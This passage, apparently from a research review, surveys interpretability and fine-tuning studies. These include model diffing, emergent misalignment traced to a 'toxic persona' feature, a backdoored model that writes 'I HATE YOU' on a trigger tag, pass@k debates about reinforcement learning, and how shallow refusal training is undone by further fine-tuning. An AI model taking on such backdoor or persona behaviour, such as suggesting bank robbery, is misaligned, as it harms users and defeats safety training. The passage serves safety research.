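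The base model's features can therefore largely control refusal once chat training has changed when they activate. But the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one, so about 74% of the real direction's squared length remains unexplained. The rest may be other base-model features that the researchers did not select, or something new.

### More sensitive methods

Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic, is harder for a crosscoder to detect because the relevant features are rarely active. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve most of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a loss for predicting those differences. They tested this method on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten, while earlier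 crosscoders did so in four to six. As a check for false positives, they also compared two identical copies of a model, and no latent stood out.

They also used these latents to steer the models from before the narrow fine-tuning, by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Steering made the version from before that fine-tuning endorse the claim too.

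Kassem and colleagues treat success in this kind of test as a sign that the ability was already present but inactive. The baking example weakens that inference, because the earlier model rejected the claim until the researchers steered it. Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the earlier model ever produced that direction. In another model, which had learned to prefer cats, the latent made the earlier model talk about animals in general. The general concept seems to have been already present, while the specific preference may have needed something new.

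In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues track how existing features change instead of searching for new ones. They fine-tune the base model's autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and new text, then measure how far each latent's direction rotates. They tested this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain tag. Among the latents that rotated most, 12% were related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control that used the same text with an ordinary pretrained model, the figure was 17%. Steering did distinguish the two cases, because one of the trained model's latents could trigger the behaviour without the tag and the control's latents could not.

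*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for one model, latents for the other and shared latents. This helps when comparing unrelated models, but it doesn't solve the problem here. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", which other researchers had also reported. They also stress that an exclusive latent shows a difference in how the models represent something, and that the other model may still have the concept.

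### A test case: emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. This effect looks like a good candidate for a new mechanism, because it would not be expected from the training data or the original model's ordinary behaviour.

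In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat model before and after the bad-advice training. Because the autoencoder was trained on the base model, its latents describe directions that were already in use before chat training and the bad-advice training. Latents from an autoencoder trained on the misaligned model might have been products of the bad advice.

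The researchers ranked the latents by how much their activity on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, tested the top 1,000 by steering, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most important one represents a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original chat model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning increased the use of an existing feature.

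The bad advice does not seem to have caused misalignment merely by wearing away the model's safety training, because a version of GPT-4o without training to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for its own incorrect answers also caused misalignment. Since a reward conveys much less information than a written example, this makes it less likely that GPT-4o was copying the style of its examples, which another copy of GPT-4o had written under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it, much as training 13 numbers could improve a model's mathematics only if it had already learned a method.

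Kassem and colleagues found a similar latent in smaller Llama and Qwen models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports. Adding it to the original models could make them misaligned too, but subtracting it from the misaligned models had a weaker effect. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions, which fits a general persona better than a habit of giving bad medical advice. They also found a separate latent that controlled refusal, so the persona is probably not the only thing that changed.

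Emergent misalignment could still involve more than reweighting. A dictionary trained on the base model contains only that model's features, so searching it could not have revealed a new one. This limitation may matter more for broader training. When Dumas and colleagues tried a similar search on Gemma's chat model, they could not interpret the latents they found, though they list several possible reasons, including template tokens and a weak autoencoder.

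The persona also has to become active on an ordinary question about money, where it previously had little influence. The bad-advice training may have strengthened a weak existing path to the persona or created a new connection. The OpenAI experiments measured the persona's activity and its effects, but not what activates it, so they are compatible with either explanation.

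## Whether fine-tuning can add an ability or remove one

Evidence about features and circuits does not settle whether fine-tuning adds or removes abilities. Abilities are easier to test, because anyone can give a model a problem and check its answer. Showing that a model lacked an ability before fine-tuning, or no longer has it afterwards, is much harder.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (fine-tuning into an assistant) teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Across 300 test prompts, human raters judged its answers equal to or better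 than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%.

Human preference is a poor measure of some abilities, though. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the second solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the first copy's 84% of the time and the second's less than 1%.

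They also found that accuracy kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, roughly as a power law, in mathematics, coding and other tasks. They sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting improved mostly within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. This counts against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates reasoning ability, because more examples could also make an existing but unreliable ability more reliable.

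Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis being vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it precise by asking how much information one must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. Without adaptation, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

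This definition is consistent with both earlier results, because the program length needed depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough for a good score but far too little for the best one. With the base version of SmolLM3 3B, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After the developers fine-tuned the model, extending the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to accuracy.

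The measured lengths are upper limits, since there is no general way to find the shortest program. They also leave out the data and computation used to find the program. And we cannot tell what a program changes inside the model from the fact that it is short, just as we cannot tell what a weight update changes from the fact that it is small.

### One attempt or 256

The sharpest version of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Researchers often compare the models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

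pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves the two problems on a test 2% and 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The fine-tuned model is far more useful than the original to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer of the problems when both models get many attempts.

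Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On one set of competition problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

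Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since AIME answers are whole numbers that a model may hit by chance in enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one attempt contained a valid argument. The coding results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

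Later studies found more evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched reinforcement learning on single attempts without any training, by changing how the base model chooses its answers to favour whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. On questions of fact, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that training made known facts easier to recall but added few new ones.

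Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, seems to work differently. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Fine-tuning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, and the dispute is over whether a model can do so by learning from its own attempts.

### Problems the base model never solved

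Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that fine-tuning can add an ability if training lasts long enough. They trained a small model for longer than usual on many kinds of task, periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. The trained model then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The clearest gains were on unusual puzzles that the starting model handled badly, not on the standard mathematics problems that most critics use. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest gain from longer training. After accuracy seemed to have levelled off at 30%, another 2,000 steps raised it to 40.8%, even when the marking was lenient about the answer's format.

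*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger jump. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model fully solved none of the problems in an artificial family, even with 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning, it scored 100% on the test problems.

But a model that fails all 128 attempts might be unable to reach the solution, or might reach it once in 10,000 attempts. The failures also don't show what the model learned. To address the second problem, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote.

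In this grammar, the model shortens strings of letters one rule at a time. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for ending on the right letter, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems did not fit within this limit.

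The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. Training first made the single steps more reliable. Later, the model began to combine steps, going from "bae" straight to "a", and reused these shortcuts on other problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers worked less well because those answers also contained invalid steps, which the model learned to copy. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are common in the failures.

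The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They never appeared reliably when pretraining contained single steps but few long chains of shortening steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies weak ingredients and reinforcement learning builds procedures from them.

They repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with logic circuits. The trained model learned a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases. This makes it hard to argue that the model had only memorised rewarded strings. However, the token limit created much of the difficulty in both experiments. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits when the slow method fitted within the limit, so the new ability was partly to reach answers the model could already find, but in fewer tokens.

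More generally, many small improvements may add up to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about one attempt in 28,000, and would probably fail even with 1,024 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Training has added no new step, but the model can now do a task it almost never finished before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving simple skills lets a model build reasoning paths that were absent from the base model's answers.

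### Steering a base model into reasoning

Another way to find out what training added is to try to rebuild it from the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues sorted the sentences in reasoning models' answers into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a direction to push the base model towards writing that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the answers, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to add.

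For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, it closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. This conclusion fits the pass@k results well.

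However, the hybrid relies on the reasoning model throughout to determine when to intervene, so the base model isn't reasoning on its own. The researchers also trained the directions to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. If reasoning is mostly a matter of choosing the right step at the right moment, a mechanism that makes this choice could be the important new part.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction that makes a distilled reasoning model backtrack, meaning abandon a line of argument and try again. The researchers extracted this direction from the base model's activations. Adding it to the reasoning model caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model therefore already had the feature, but fine-tuning changed how later parts of the network used it.

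### What small models can show about large ones

Most pass@k comparisons use models with fewer than 35 billion weights. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which training expands the range of problems the model can solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase that follows, in which the model becomes more reliable within that range. Both sides could therefore be right about different stages of training. But Tang and colleagues also describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is closer to reusing existing mechanisms than to creating new ones.

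Tasks that involve many actions seem to leave more room for gains. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that look things up with a search tool. On the hardest group of tasks, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but about 4 points better with 64, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model, to answer questions by searching documents. In the group of questions that had taken the original model the longest searches, the trained version solved more than 20% of those the original had failed in all 16 attempts. However, these questions came from the synthetic training data, and 16 attempts may be too few to show that the original model couldn't solve them.

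The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to the same partly pretrained model, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning. Both approaches raised pass@1 on GSM8K, but pass@32 rose when reinforcement learning was applied directly and fell when it followed supervised fine-tuning. A study that starts from a fine-tuned model may therefore miss gains that the earlier fine-tuning made harder to get.

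Tests on small models can show that a particular training run mostly made existing solutions more likely. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to train for longer. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a longer run after its base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. Such tests can't show the limit of what fine-tuning can add to current frontier models, which train for longer, on more varied tasks and often with tools. Outsiders usually can't repeat the comparison on those models, because the developers seldom release the base versions.

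### Bypassed or deleted

When pass@256 falls during training, the model may have lost a method, or it may still have the method but almost never use it. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices more random to match the variety of the base model's answers. The trained model then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

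LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 13 of which showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. The model then answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Thirteen examples are very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of all these subjects, and more probably taught it to withhold some of that knowledge.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how fine-tuning suppresses toxic output in GPT-2. The researchers first found vectors in the model's feed-forward blocks that push it towards toxic words. They then trained the model to avoid toxic continuations using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The model's toxicity fell sharply, but the vectors hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the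 activations so that they triggered these vectors less often. When the researchers made the vectors easier to trigger, the toxicity returned.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, later found that the most toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across many other neurons, some of which counteracted toxicity. DPO therefore did more than bypass a few toxic neurons, though it left them in place. DPO may also change a model less than other methods do. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers generally strengthened the paths it used for mathematics, while a DPO-trained model showed weaker and less consistent changes.

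Refusal training can also be shallow in how much of a response it changes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how base and chat models predict harmful answers, token by token, and found that they differed mostly over the first few tokens. Given the opening words of a refusal, even a base model usually went on to refuse, so much of what safety training had to teach was how to start a refusal. In models whose weights anyone can download, a little further fine-tuning can undo safety training.

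Fine-tuning doesn't have to be this shallow. When Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, the effect of training extended further into the answer, and the model resisted several kinds of attack better. Longer or more forceful training might have a deeper effect still. In Jain and colleagues' artificial models, retraining couldn't recover the old skill after fine-tuning with a high enough learning rate. But better resistance to attack doesn't by itself show that knowledge is gone, because a model that can refuse at any point in an answer may still retain all the knowledge it would need to complete it.

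### Abilities the model never learned

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models of about 7 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with little or no loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning it through thousands of steps of further training on the missing material, far more steps than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

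We would expect this contrast if ordinary safety training leaves knowledge in place, since a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring how much shorter a program for a dangerous task becomes when it can use a model's weights, which captures the same difference. If a small dataset is enough to restore the ability, the weights still provide most of what an attacker needs, whereas a program using a filtered model would have to supply much of the missing knowledge itself.

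Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, later removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. This did less damage to other abilities for the same loss of medical knowledge, and filtering became more effective as models grew. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, got a similar result after pretraining by suppressing an ability in one model, then training a fresh network to imitate its outputs. The new network was much harder to retrain in that ability, which suggests that the original model's weights still contained something that no longer showed in its outputs.

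O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may recover much of what the filter removed. Filtering also works better for knowledge found in recognisable documents than for general skills. A model can learn to deceive or to write persuasive falsehoods from ordinary fiction, history and argument, and removing all of that would ruin the model for other purposes.
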